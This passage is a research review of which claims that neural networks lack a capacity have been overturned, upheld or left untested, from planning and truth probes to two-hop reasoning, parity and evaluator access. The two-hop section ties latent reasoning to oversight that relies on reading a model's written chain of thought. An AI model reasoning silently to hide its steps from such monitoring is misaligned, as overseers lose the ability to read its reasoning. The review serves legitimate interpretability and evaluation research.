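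Othello-GPT refutes the general claim that learning to predict sequences can teach a network nothing beyond surface statistics. Philosophical papers have read it in roughly this way. Beckmann and Queloz treat it as evidence of an internal model of an external state, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats it as a case of a network learning a hidden model of the game. But Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 "words" and trained on millions of error-free records of one small, deterministic world, whereas chatbots learn from human writing, which is full of mistakes, fiction and things left unsaid. The experiment therefore did not test the claim that a particular chatbot has no model of the world, and the disputed case of a network trained on planetary orbits suggests that a network can predict well without learning the underlying rules.

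### Rhymes and planning ahead

The argument that language models do not plan resembles the argument about surface statistics. A model is trained to predict the next token and writes one token at a time, so presumably it also decides one token at a time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's researchers expected their model Claude 3.5 Haiku to write verse without much forethought, looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line. They "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead", but found that it did.

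Their main example was a couplet. They supplied a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model's second line compared his hunger to a starving rabbit's. Using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, the researchers found that patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had started the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" pattern there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. The words before the ending changed too, so the model was choosing them to fit the planned ending. In a random sample of 25 poems, forcing in a planned word this way made the model end its line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

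The evidence had limits. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and couldn't tell whether the model had improvised the rest or their tool had missed the plan. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Outsiders cannot inspect Claude's internal activity, so they could not repeat the experiment on the same model.

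It is also not clear whose claim the study overturned. Anthropic's guess would not appear on a list of published claims, because the company published it together with its refutation. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites a better candidate. In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and co-authors argued that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. Maar and colleagues think this argument naturally covers silent planning. But they also point out that a rhyming line needs little planning, and that people, who are not very good planners in general, still plan a few words ahead when they speak. The rabbit couplet refutes the idea that a model never looks past the next word, but it has little bearing on whether a model can silently work out a long sequence of actions.

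#### Four follow-ups

Researchers then looked for planning in open-weight models. They distinguish two parts of it. In forward planning, the model represents a word before writing it, and that representation causes the word to appear later. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words in between to lead up to the target word. Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to do both.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers set by training). It replied with a good rhyme about a crunchy habit. To count as planning, a pattern had to point to a specific later word, and suppressing it early had to change the next token and some of the words in between, and remove the later word. No pattern in the model met this standard. The patterns that favoured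 "habit" only began to affect the output at the last word, so Nainani and colleagues concluded that the model had improvised.

The same model did plan in some coding tasks. Nainani and colleagues analysed 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve, and classified 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They were unable to classify the rest. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. At a point where it could have closed a bracket and finished, it wrote a comma, because it was already preparing to write the "1" that selects the second element. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "1", the model closed the bracket and the program failed. So it would be false to say that Gemma-2-2B cannot plan, though it may have improvised the couplet.

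Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activity at the end of lines with one rhyme and at the end of lines with another, then added the difference to its activity at the end of a new first line. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", for instance, they could push a model towards words that rhyme with "light". In nearly all the models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as correct rhymes normally did. To test for backward planning, they gave each model the second lines it had written, without the first lines or the final rhyming words, and had it fill in the endings. All the models produced words with the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the second line had been leading to that rhyme. They conclude that silent planning is universal and is present in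 models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, are much more cautious about small models. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". A model can choose "an" over "a" only if it has some information about the noun to come. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably got "an" right, while the two smallest always wrote "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had the beginnings of a mechanism. When the researchers multiplied the strength of the "accountant" patterns by five, these models became far more likely to write "an".

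Couplets were harder for the models. Hanna and Ameisen could make the larger models switch to a new rhyme, with about 40 per cent accuracy, by altering the rhyme patterns at the end of the first line. But the words that the altered models wrote before the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach. Even the 14-billion-parameter model seldom planned more than a short phrase ahead.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked the narrower question of where in the model the rhyme information sits when it takes effect. They examined 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Linear probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, and did so better in each family's largest model than in its smallest. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B this redirected the rhyme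 in up to 63 per cent of attempts, although with only five pairs of poems the true figure could plausibly be between 48 and 78 per cent. In the other 13 models it had almost no effect. Making the same replacement at the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme in most of those 13, so they seem to take the rhyme directly from that word and not use the copy at the line break.

#### Do small models plan?

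Taken at face value, these papers place the start of planning at 1 billion parameters, at 14 billion, or at 27 billion in one family only. Much of the disagreement comes from where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues got their effect in every model at the last word of the first line, the word that the next line has to rhyme with. Changing the activity there may amount to changing the word itself. A model that improvised the next line and found a rhyme only on reaching its end would respond the same way. At the line break, where this explanation is less plausible, they found a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which fits well with what Ma and Rui found.

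The standards also differ. Maar and colleagues counted any shift between "a" and "an" in the expected direction as a sign of planning, and found such a shift in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen asked how often a model chose the right article, so a weak tendency that counted as planning under the first standard would fail theirs.

Findings on backward planning in verse still conflict. Maar and colleagues' fill-in test, which involves no intervention, suggests that even small models write lines whose earlier words prepare for the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found no such preparation, but they kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while testing whether the middle words helped produce it. The steering may have been strong enough to hide a small contribution from those words. The evidence probably supports slight preparation in small models and something closer to a plan in a few larger ones.

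The claim that language models never plan is still overturned, but more narrowly than the rabbit example suggests. Ma and Rui also used probes to predict ordinary prose from a model's activity, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. Rhyme is unusual because it determines far in advance what sort of word the model will need.

### True sentences and the word "not"

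In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a language model's activity whether a statement was true. A probe that has found a representation of truth should also work on negated statements. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann checked this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* by training probes on plain statements, like "Paris is the capital of France", and testing them on negated ones, like "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes often did no better than guessing.

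One possible explanation was that the models had no general representation of truth, only patterns tied to particular kinds of sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann avoided claiming this, but someone else might easily have based a claim of absence on their null result.

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained the failure in a 2024 paper, *Truth is Universal*. They found that truth affects a model's activity along two directions. Call them **g** and **h**. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving aside the topic of the sentence, the activity is then roughly

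*t***g** + *tp***h**.

The first direction separates true from false in every sentence. The second also separates them, but it reverses when the sentence contains a negation. Among plain statements, true and false ones therefore differ along **g** + **h**, and a probe trained only on these will learn that combined direction. Among negated statements they differ along **g** − **h**. How well the probe transfers depends on the overlap between the two:

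(**g** + **h**) · (**g** − **h**) = |**g**|² − |**h**|².

If **g** and **h** are equally long, the overlap is zero and the probe does no better than chance on negated statements. If **h** is longer, the probe systematically labels true negated statements false and false ones true. Training on both kinds of sentence fixes this by letting the probe isolate **g**. A detector built this way classified about 94 per cent of factual statements correctly. The two directions appeared in models from four families, with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

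This overturned the pessimistic reading of the null result, at least for simple factual sentences in models of that size. It did not show that the models believe anything, because a probe cannot show how a model uses a pattern.

### Word order without position codes

The transformer is the architecture behind almost all current language models. Its central operation, attention, updates each token by taking a weighted average of information from other tokens. An average doesn't depend on the order of the things averaged, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look the same. Ashish Vaswani and co-authors, who introduced the transformer in 2017, therefore argued that designers have to supply information about position. They added a code for "first", "second" and so on to each token, and most later designers have used some version of this idea.

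The argument that a transformer needs positional encodings to track token order is valid if every token can attend to every other, because shuffling the input then only shuffles the output in the same way. But GPT-type models have a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the output can depend on order even without those encodings. Suppose a start marker carries the number 1 in some slot and all other tokens carry 0. If the token in position *n* averages equally over every token it can attend to, including the marker, it gets 1/*n*. The second token gets 1/2 and the tenth gets 1/10, so each token has a number that identifies its position.

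In 2022 Adi Haviv and co-authors tested whether real models learn something of this kind. They trained GPT-type models without position codes, and these models predicted text nearly as well as ordinary ones. Probes could also estimate a token's position from the models' internal activity. Haviv and co-authors conjectured that the models compute how many tokens come before each one. When they removed the codes from models that read in both directions, performance was far worse, as the symmetry argument predicts.

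The scope of this reversal is unusually clear. The mathematics is correct, and the claim still holds for networks without a mask. It failed only when people extended it to masked models, much as the perceptron theorem failed only when people extended it to networks with more layers.

A chess study is sometimes grouped with these cases. In 2024 Erik Jenner and co-authors looked inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess network, and found representations of the best moves up to three half-moves ahead, according to a summary by Nainani and colleagues. This is good evidence that a network can learn to look ahead, but it is harder to count as a reversal because there is no obvious published claim that Leela's network lacked this ability.

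### Arguments from outside and searches inside

The cases include five claims if we leave out the chess network and count the linear code separately. The grounds for these claims differ sharply.

| Claim of absence | Ground | Contrary evidence | How far the reversal reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence training teaches only surface statistics | Argument from training | Othello-GPT tracks the board and uses it | The general principle, but not any particular chatbot |
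| Othello-GPT has no linear code for the board | Search of the internals | Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" | The general wording, but not a code for black and white |
| Language models do not plan ahead | Argument from training | Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku | "No model plans", but not claims about every small model |
| Models have no general code for truth | Search of the internals | Two truth directions instead of one | Simple statements in models of moderate size |
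| Transformers cannot track order without position codes | Argument from architecture | GPT-type models learn position anyway | Models with a causal mask only |

Three of the five reversals overturned arguments that people had made without looking inside a network. These reversals are good reasons not to conclude that a network lacks a capacity just because nobody trained it for that capacity or built it in. They are not direct evidence about how reliable claims of absence are when someone has looked inside.

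The other two reversals concern internal searches, but neither is quite the case that would most worry a careful researcher, in which a team searches for a capacity, reports that the network lacks it, and turns out to be wrong. Li and colleagues had already found the board with a stronger probe and were wrong only about its format. Levinstein and Herrmann reported only that a method had failed. Nobody prominent had asserted the fourth claim in the table, so a strict rule that counted only published statements would exclude it.

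Still, the two searches failed for similar reasons. In each, the property the researchers were looking for reversed its sign depending on a second property that their probe did not account for. For the Othello discs, the second property was whose turn it was, and for the true sentences, it was whether they contained a negation. A linear probe can miss such a property almost completely even when the network represents it clearly. Before reporting an absence, researchers can check for this problem by training a separate probe for each value of any likely second property, or by adding a layer to the probe, which is how Li and colleagues found the board.

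The planning studies may eventually supply the missing kind of case. Nainani and colleagues searched Gemma-2-2B for a plan behind its carrot couplet and found none, and Hanna and Ameisen found no backward planning in the Qwen-3 couplets. Both null results concern the internals of named models on a defined task. If someone later finds the plans with a better tool, those reversals would help show how far to trust such searches.

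## Which claims have held up under test, and which are in dispute?

Several well-known claims that neural networks lack a capacity have survived repeated tests, though often in a narrower form than first stated. They concern how language models store facts, whether these models can combine two facts without writing out intermediate steps, whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity, and whether a transformer can tell an odd number of 1s from an even number.

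### The reversal curse

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and co-authors reported that a language model trained on "A is B" usually cannot retrieve "B is A", a failure they called the reversal curse. Some of their test facts were invented. A model that had learned that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" could say what she directed, but could not name her when given the title. The failure affects only facts that a model has to recall from training. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that strong models can often reverse a fact when it is in the prompt.

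The usual explanation is that next-token prediction on "A is B" trains a model to produce B after A but not A after B. In 2024, Hanlin Zhu and co-authors proved that in a simplified one-layer transformer, training on the forward sentence drives the probability of the forward answer towards 1 but leaves the reverse answer no more likely than a random guess.

A proposed explanation for the behavioural failure is that the model has no single internal record of a fact that it can look up from either end. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this by correcting the failure through training and then examining what had changed inside the model. The training data gave most facts in both directions, so that a model could learn that the relations were reversible, and gave the rest in only one. In the largest dataset, the researchers withheld 200 of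 the 40,000 possible sentences about 1,000 invented entities.

Models trained in the ordinary way scored close to zero on the withheld reversals, and two alternatives did better. Masked language modelling, which hides words anywhere in a sentence and trains the model to fill them in from the words on both sides, got between 60 and 100 per cent of reversals right, depending on the dataset. The other method keeps a left-to-right model but shows it each sentence twice, first with a blank and then complete. It got between 17 and nearly 100 per cent right. When the researchers never blanked out A, so that the model never had to work back to it from B, accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets where they could run the comparison. The improvement therefore seems to depend on direct practice at producing A.

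Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for signs that the cured models stored a fact and its reverse as a single record. If they did, a model's activity on a fact and on its reverse should have been more alike than its activity on two unrelated facts, but the two patterns were far apart. They also trained a linear probe to recognise the difference in activity between a fact and its reverse. In the left-to-right model, the probe could not distinguish this from the difference between a fact and an unrelated one. In the masked model, it mostly confused reversals with other facts about the same subject. The researchers conclude that both models store the two directions as separate entries.

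This is a null result from a linear search, the kind that missed the Othello board, and Coda-Forno and colleagues say that a nonlinear link between the two entries remains possible. But an independent line of theory also points to separate entries. Jeon and colleagues studied masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks in any order and suffer much less from the reversal curse. In a one-layer version, the support that a word B gives to the answer A is a product

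*α* × *Y*(A, B),

where *Y*(A, B) is a stored number that doesn't depend on where the words stand, and *α* is the attention that the blank pays to B. Practice at filling the blank in "___ is B" raises *Y*(A, B), and "B is ___" then draws on the same number. That explains how the practice transfers to the new word order. But the support that A gives to B is a different number, *Y*(B, A), which grows only when B is the blank. Even a model that escapes the curse in this way has learned the fact twice.

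#### A cure that keeps the usual objective

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed only the training data, not the objective. They made up 100 married couples and trained a 1-billion-parameter model with extra sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which don't reveal who the husband is. Accuracy on reverse questions rose from about zero to about 50 per cent. It was nearly 100 per cent when the names were single tokens and only 10 per cent when they were three tokens long. The plainer wording "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help.

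Ma and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that the reversal curse is a fundamental limit of left-to-right models. It is good evidence, because they never trained the model on the reverse questions. But their extra sentences do make it produce "Alice" as an answer, so the result is compatible with what Coda-Forno and colleagues found about practice at producing A.

The claim that left-to-right models can never make the reversal has therefore been overturned. The narrower claim, that ordinary training on one direction alone does not teach the other, has held up. Both teams trained ordinary models for comparison, in effect retesting the original finding, and all of these models scored near zero on the reversal.

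### Combining two facts without writing anything down

Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" takes two steps, from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call Lennon the bridge. Models usually do well when they can write out the steps, which is called chain of thought. People who hope to supervise AI systems by reading their written reasoning care whether models can also do this silently, because a model that has to write down its steps cannot easily hide them.

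A model can answer a multi-hop question correctly without reasoning through the steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" only because it has often seen her name near those words. Yang and colleagues therefore leave out questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training.

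Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing 693 trios of a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. They taught these to four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small set of texts). For 450 trios, the training texts included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn the skill. For the other 243, the texts included only the two separate facts. The models recalled those facts and could mostly combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

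The researchers tried two remedies, and neither worked. A network works through its layers in one direction, so it has to find the bridge in an earlier layer than the one where it looks up the second fact. They therefore forced the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into the upper ones. If the wrong order had been the only obstacle, the model should have answered about half the questions correctly even without this change, because facts scattered at random would be in the right order half the time. They also added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge in a middle layer.

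Balesni and colleagues first released their paper as *The Two-Hop Curse*, claiming in the subtitle that models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. The current version has a milder title and conclusion. The models combined two invented facts when both were in the same training document or in the prompt, and they could combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew. Balesni and colleagues now call language models "undeniably capable" of two-hop reasoning without writing out the steps. They warn that artificial experiments can produce spurious failures, and that memorised answers can produce spurious successes.

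#### Where the failure comes from

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier studies which found that a model often retrieves the right bridge but then doesn't use it in its later layers. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) attributes this failure, for newly taught facts, to fine-tuning itself. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on the fact that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. It will give the new citizenship when asked for it, but when asked who heads the country she is a citizen of, it may name the leader of her old country. Shi argues that fine-tuning trains the model to produce "Japan" near its output but does little to change the middle layers, where the second step picks up which country the question is about.

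Shi tested this with a causal intervention on 213 questions. At the point where the question refers to the woman's country, Shi replaced the model's activity with the activity the original model has when it reads the correct country's name. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from between 21 and 28 per cent, depending on how the fact had been taught, to about 54 per cent. The second step evidently works if it gets the right input. Shi then added a term to the training objective that pushes the model's activity at that point towards the same pattern. This raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 17 to 49 per cent on a benchmark by Balesni and colleagues that pairs an invented fact with a real one. Naming the bridge in the question raised it to 67 per cent, so the new method achieved most of that gain.

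These experiments all combine a newly taught fact with one that the model already knew. They don't test the more negative original finding, which was about two facts that a model learned separately by fine-tuning.

In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) give another reason to think that the training method matters. They trained networks from scratch on an artificial corpus and tested them with questions about bridges that had never appeared in a two-hop example. A standard transformer answered almost none of these questions. Some versions of a redesigned looped transformer, which runs its layers more than once and passes the bridge from one round to the next, answered nearly all of them, but only when the training objective counted just the answer. When the objective covered every token, as it does for ordinary language models, accuracy rose and then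 fell, although the network could still recall both facts.

#### Size and frontier models

The failure also occurs when all the facts are in the prompt rather than stored in the network. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Each prompt listed the birth years of three people. For a second group of three, it gave no years, only the name of someone in the first group with a matching birth year. The models had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. A random guess among the three years would be right 33 per cent of the time. The models could repeat a stated birth year almost perfectly, but nearly all stayed within five percentage points of chance on the two-hop question. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50 per cent, and they lost most of this advantage when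 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

Allen-Zhu thinks larger models with more training may well learn the skill, and tests of frontier models suggest they have. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on LessWrong, reports that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of two-hop questions and 34 per cent of three-hop questions without writing any steps. Claude Opus 4 scored 31 and 7 per cent.

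In a small test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reported in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 new questions and ran each at least 20 times. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens. One question required the model to identify Einstein's birthplace, the river that runs through it, a capital city on that river, the inventor the city's airport is named after, and the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Astra answered correctly 20 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 62 per cent when the question named the birthplace, Ulm, to 70 per cent when it named the river, and to 100 per cent when it named the capital. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0, 4, 0 and 30 per cent on the same four versions.

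Memorised answers can't easily explain that gradient, because the answer is the same in every version and only the number of steps changes. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps and Sol's at two or three. But Subramani describes Astra as a looped transformer, so its advantage may come from its architecture and may not extend to ordinary transformers of the same size.

The two-hop curse now looks like several claims with different outcomes:

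| Claim | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No language model can combine two facts silently | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra often do | Overturned |
| Models cannot combine a newly taught fact with an old one | 17 per cent after plain fine-tuning, 49 per cent with Shi's method | Overturned |
| Models cannot combine two facts taught separately by ordinary fine-tuning | Four models at chance, and two failed remedies | Held for the models tested |
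| General training up to 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens does not teach reliable two-hop reasoning | About 50 per cent at best, against 33 per cent for guessing | Held, with a partial exception at the largest size |

### Predicting orbits without Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would make the advance from Johannes Kepler's ellipses to Isaac Newton's law of gravity. Kepler could predict a planet's position because he knew that it moved in an ellipse. Newton's law explained the ellipse and also applied to problems that didn't involve planets.

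They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems with an *R*² above 0.9999. (*R*² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a set of predictions accounts for, and 1 is perfect.) Vafa and colleagues then gave the network a new task and a limited amount of data to learn it from. The task was to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

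*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of planet and sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A network that already kept track of masses and distances should have needed little help to combine them.

The network's predictions of the force were poor. To find out what rule it was following, the researchers used software that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They applied it to five samples of solar systems and got five formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance. When they repeated the procedure with a model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the software recovered the correct law every time. This comparison strengthens the study because it shows that the test could have found Newton's law if the network had been using it.

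#### A second look at Othello

Vafa and colleagues also applied their method to networks trained on Othello, and the results complicate the reversal described earlier. The networks mostly chose legal moves. But when they learned a new task from a few examples, they did not treat identical boards alike and distinguish different ones, as a player who thought in terms of boards would. When the researchers trained a network to output the board, it frequently got some discs wrong and still had the right set of legal moves. They suggest that such networks recover "enough of" the board to determine the legal moves.

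This doesn't contradict the evidence that Li and colleagues obtained by altering Othello-GPT's internal board. A network can represent the board when it chooses a move but not use that representation when it learns something else. So the claim that Othello-GPT has no representation of the board remains overturned. The claim that Othello networks lack a *model of the game* is in dispute, because people disagree about how widely a network must be able to use a representation before it counts as a model.

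#### What the orbit network was missing

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the orbit network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found a likely cause of its failure. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. Each token starts training with a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe could read the true coordinates off the trained tokens with an *R*² of only about 0.86, and that a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network that cannot locate the planet accurately cannot work out its distance from the sun, and so cannot work out the force. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store positions in some nonlinear form that a linear probe would miss, but their finding is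 consistent with the earlier failure.

They then trained networks of their own on a simpler problem, with one planet, a fixed sun and a single time step. These networks received coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training so that they learned to recover from small errors. The last change was to vary how many past positions a network could see. The reason can be read off a standard approximation for a moving body. If **r** is the planet's position and Δ*t* the time step, then

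**r**(next) ≈ 2**r**(now) − **r**(previous) + **a**(Δ*t*)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term corrects for gravity, and the acceleration **a** depends only on the planet's position. A network given only two positions has no curve to extend, so it has to compute something equivalent to the pull of the sun.

Linear probes found what this reasoning predicts:

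| Past positions visible | *R*² for the gravitational force | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

When given a long series of points, the network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, and predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore did not favor Newton's approach.

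The original claim has held for the network it was about, and Liu and colleagues strengthened it by identifying a specific defect. They read the earlier study as suggesting that general-purpose transformers cannot learn such laws, and their counterexample overturned that broader claim. But the counterexample is weaker than the original null result in one respect, because it rests on probes alone, whereas Vafa's team tested whether the network could use its knowledge on a new task. A network trained on two positions that then passed the force test would be a much more convincing counterexample.

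### Parity: a theorem and a construction

The remaining case starts from a proof about the parity problem, which is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. For two-digit strings, this is the exclusive-or function, which the perceptron could not compute. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019), Michael Hahn proved that no transformer with hard attention can solve the problem for strings of every length.

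With hard attention, each token takes information only from the highest-scoring position. Hahn showed that, for any transformer of this kind, one can fix some of the digits in a long string so that the output depends on only a small number of the others, and this number does not grow with the string's length. A long enough string therefore has an unfixed digit that does not affect the output. Flipping that digit changes the correct answer but not the transformer's, so the transformer must be wrong either before or after the flip.

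Practical language models use soft attention, the weighted averaging described earlier. For these networks, Hahn proved the weaker result that changing one digit in a string of length *n* shifts the output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The network's confidence therefore falls as strings get longer, but a low-confidence answer can still be right. Neither result proves that "transformers cannot compute parity", though both are easily shortened to that claim. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) states the impossibility result with its restriction to hard attention.

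In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), David Chiang and Peter Cholak refuted the shortened version by writing down the weights of a soft-attention transformer that solves parity at any length. The first layer averages the digits, which gives *k*/*n* if *k* of the *n* digits are 1s. The code for each position *i* contains *i*/*n* and a number that is −1 at odd positions and +1 at even ones. The second layer uses these codes to test whether position *k* is odd or even. If a string of ten digits has six 1s, for example, the average is 0.6, which matches the sixth position, where the alternating number is +1, for even. Chiang and Cholak also showed that layer normalization, a rescaling step that most transformers include, can remove the loss of confidence.

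Later papers have brought this construction closer to practical models and have also proved a limit. Chiang and Cholak's position codes depend on the length of the string, and *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a later design. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) describes a four-layer transformer whose position codes do not depend on length and which also works with the causal mask that GPT-type models use. The same paper proves that no one-layer transformer can solve parity. The proof counts how many digits of a string would each change the answer if flipped. For parity the count is always *n*, since every digit matters, but for a one-layer transformer the average count can grow only about as fast as √*n*, apart from logarithmic factors. At a length of 10,000, parity requires a count of 10,000, while the one-layer limit is on the order of 100 before those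 factors.

Training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) reports that training transformers to solve parity with high accuracy seems extremely difficult, even though soft attention can express the solution. The claim that transformers cannot represent parity is therefore false for soft attention, but the claim that ordinary training rarely teaches them parity has so far held. Hahn's theorem doesn't explain why these trained models fail, although the theorem and the training difficulty may both arise because changing any single digit changes the answer.

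### Why "held" does not mean "proved"

A single model that has X refutes the claim that "no model has X". No finite number of tests can verify such a claim, because there is always another model, training method or place to look. GPT-6 Astra refuted the claim that no language model can chain several facts silently, despite the failures of earlier models. So "held" can only mean that a claim has survived a test that could have refuted it.

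The number of tests still matters. Suppose researchers pick 60 models at random from a large collection and find X in none of them. If the test never misses X, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of the models in the collection have it. If the test misses X half the time, that limit rises to about 10 per cent. The calculation does not cover models outside the collection, including any that developers train next year with a different objective or architecture. Models of that kind overturned the general versions of the claims about reversal and orbits.

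Restricting a claim to one model, as in "This network does not use Newton's law," doesn't entirely remove the difficulty, because the network can receive endlessly many inputs and might represent the law in endlessly many ways. Vafa and colleagues could still make a strong case because their comparison model showed what success would have looked like.

A claim about how often something happens can survive a single counterexample. The finding that models seldom plan far ahead, for example, would still hold if one model were found to plan a whole paragraph.

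Only a proof can verify a claim about every network in an unlimited class, and the proof applies only to networks that meet its exact definitions. Such a proof exists for one-layer transformers and parity.

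## Which claims have never been properly tested?

Many claims that a network lacks a capacity have been neither overturned nor upheld, because no test so far could have refuted them. This can happen because nobody has said what would refute the claim, because outsiders cannot examine the systems it covers, or because researchers' tests were too weak to detect the capacity.

### Claims with no refuting result

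Claims about felt experience are the clearest example. To refute the claim that no language model is conscious, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be one, a researcher would have to know what to look for. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes the leading approach, which is to take the mechanisms that neuroscientists have tentatively linked to consciousness in humans and ask whether an AI system could have them. This produces evidence only if we assume that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever carries them out. Even then, theories may disagree about whether the same system is conscious.

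McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism about artificial consciousness*, describes a field divided between functional views, which are sympathetic to artificial consciousness, and biological views, which are sceptical of it. He argues that there is so little evidence to be had that only agnosticism is justifiable. In an article from the University of Cambridge, he says that at best we are "an intellectual revolution away from any kind of viable consciousness test". *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) argues that science cannot answer the question at all, because it is a first-person question. If so, the claim that no language model is conscious will stay untested however good the tools become.

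An untested claim can still be more or less probable. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), discussing work by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, notes that a theory may justify different degrees of belief about different architectures without settling the matter. If the claim is only that a model lacks one particular mechanism, researchers can check it.

### Systems that outsiders cannot open

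A clear claim can go untested because it concerns the internal activity of a model whose developer keeps the weights private. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, wanted to recheck an experiment on Anthropic's Claude models but had to use four open-weight models, because the original model is not accessible outside Anthropic.

Professional evaluators have sometimes had little more access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that for its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let it send the model text and read its replies and raw written reasoning, and provided a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. METR's list of what it received includes no access to the model's internal activity, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published report. Apollo Research, another evaluator, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary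 for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders' access is too limited for meaningful safety assessments.

This may be changing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces a pilot with four outside organisations, including METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. But according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

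A developer can test its own closed model, as Anthropic did with Claude's rhymes. The claim then counts as tested, but a list of claims should note who ran the test.

### Weak tests and the dispute over introspection

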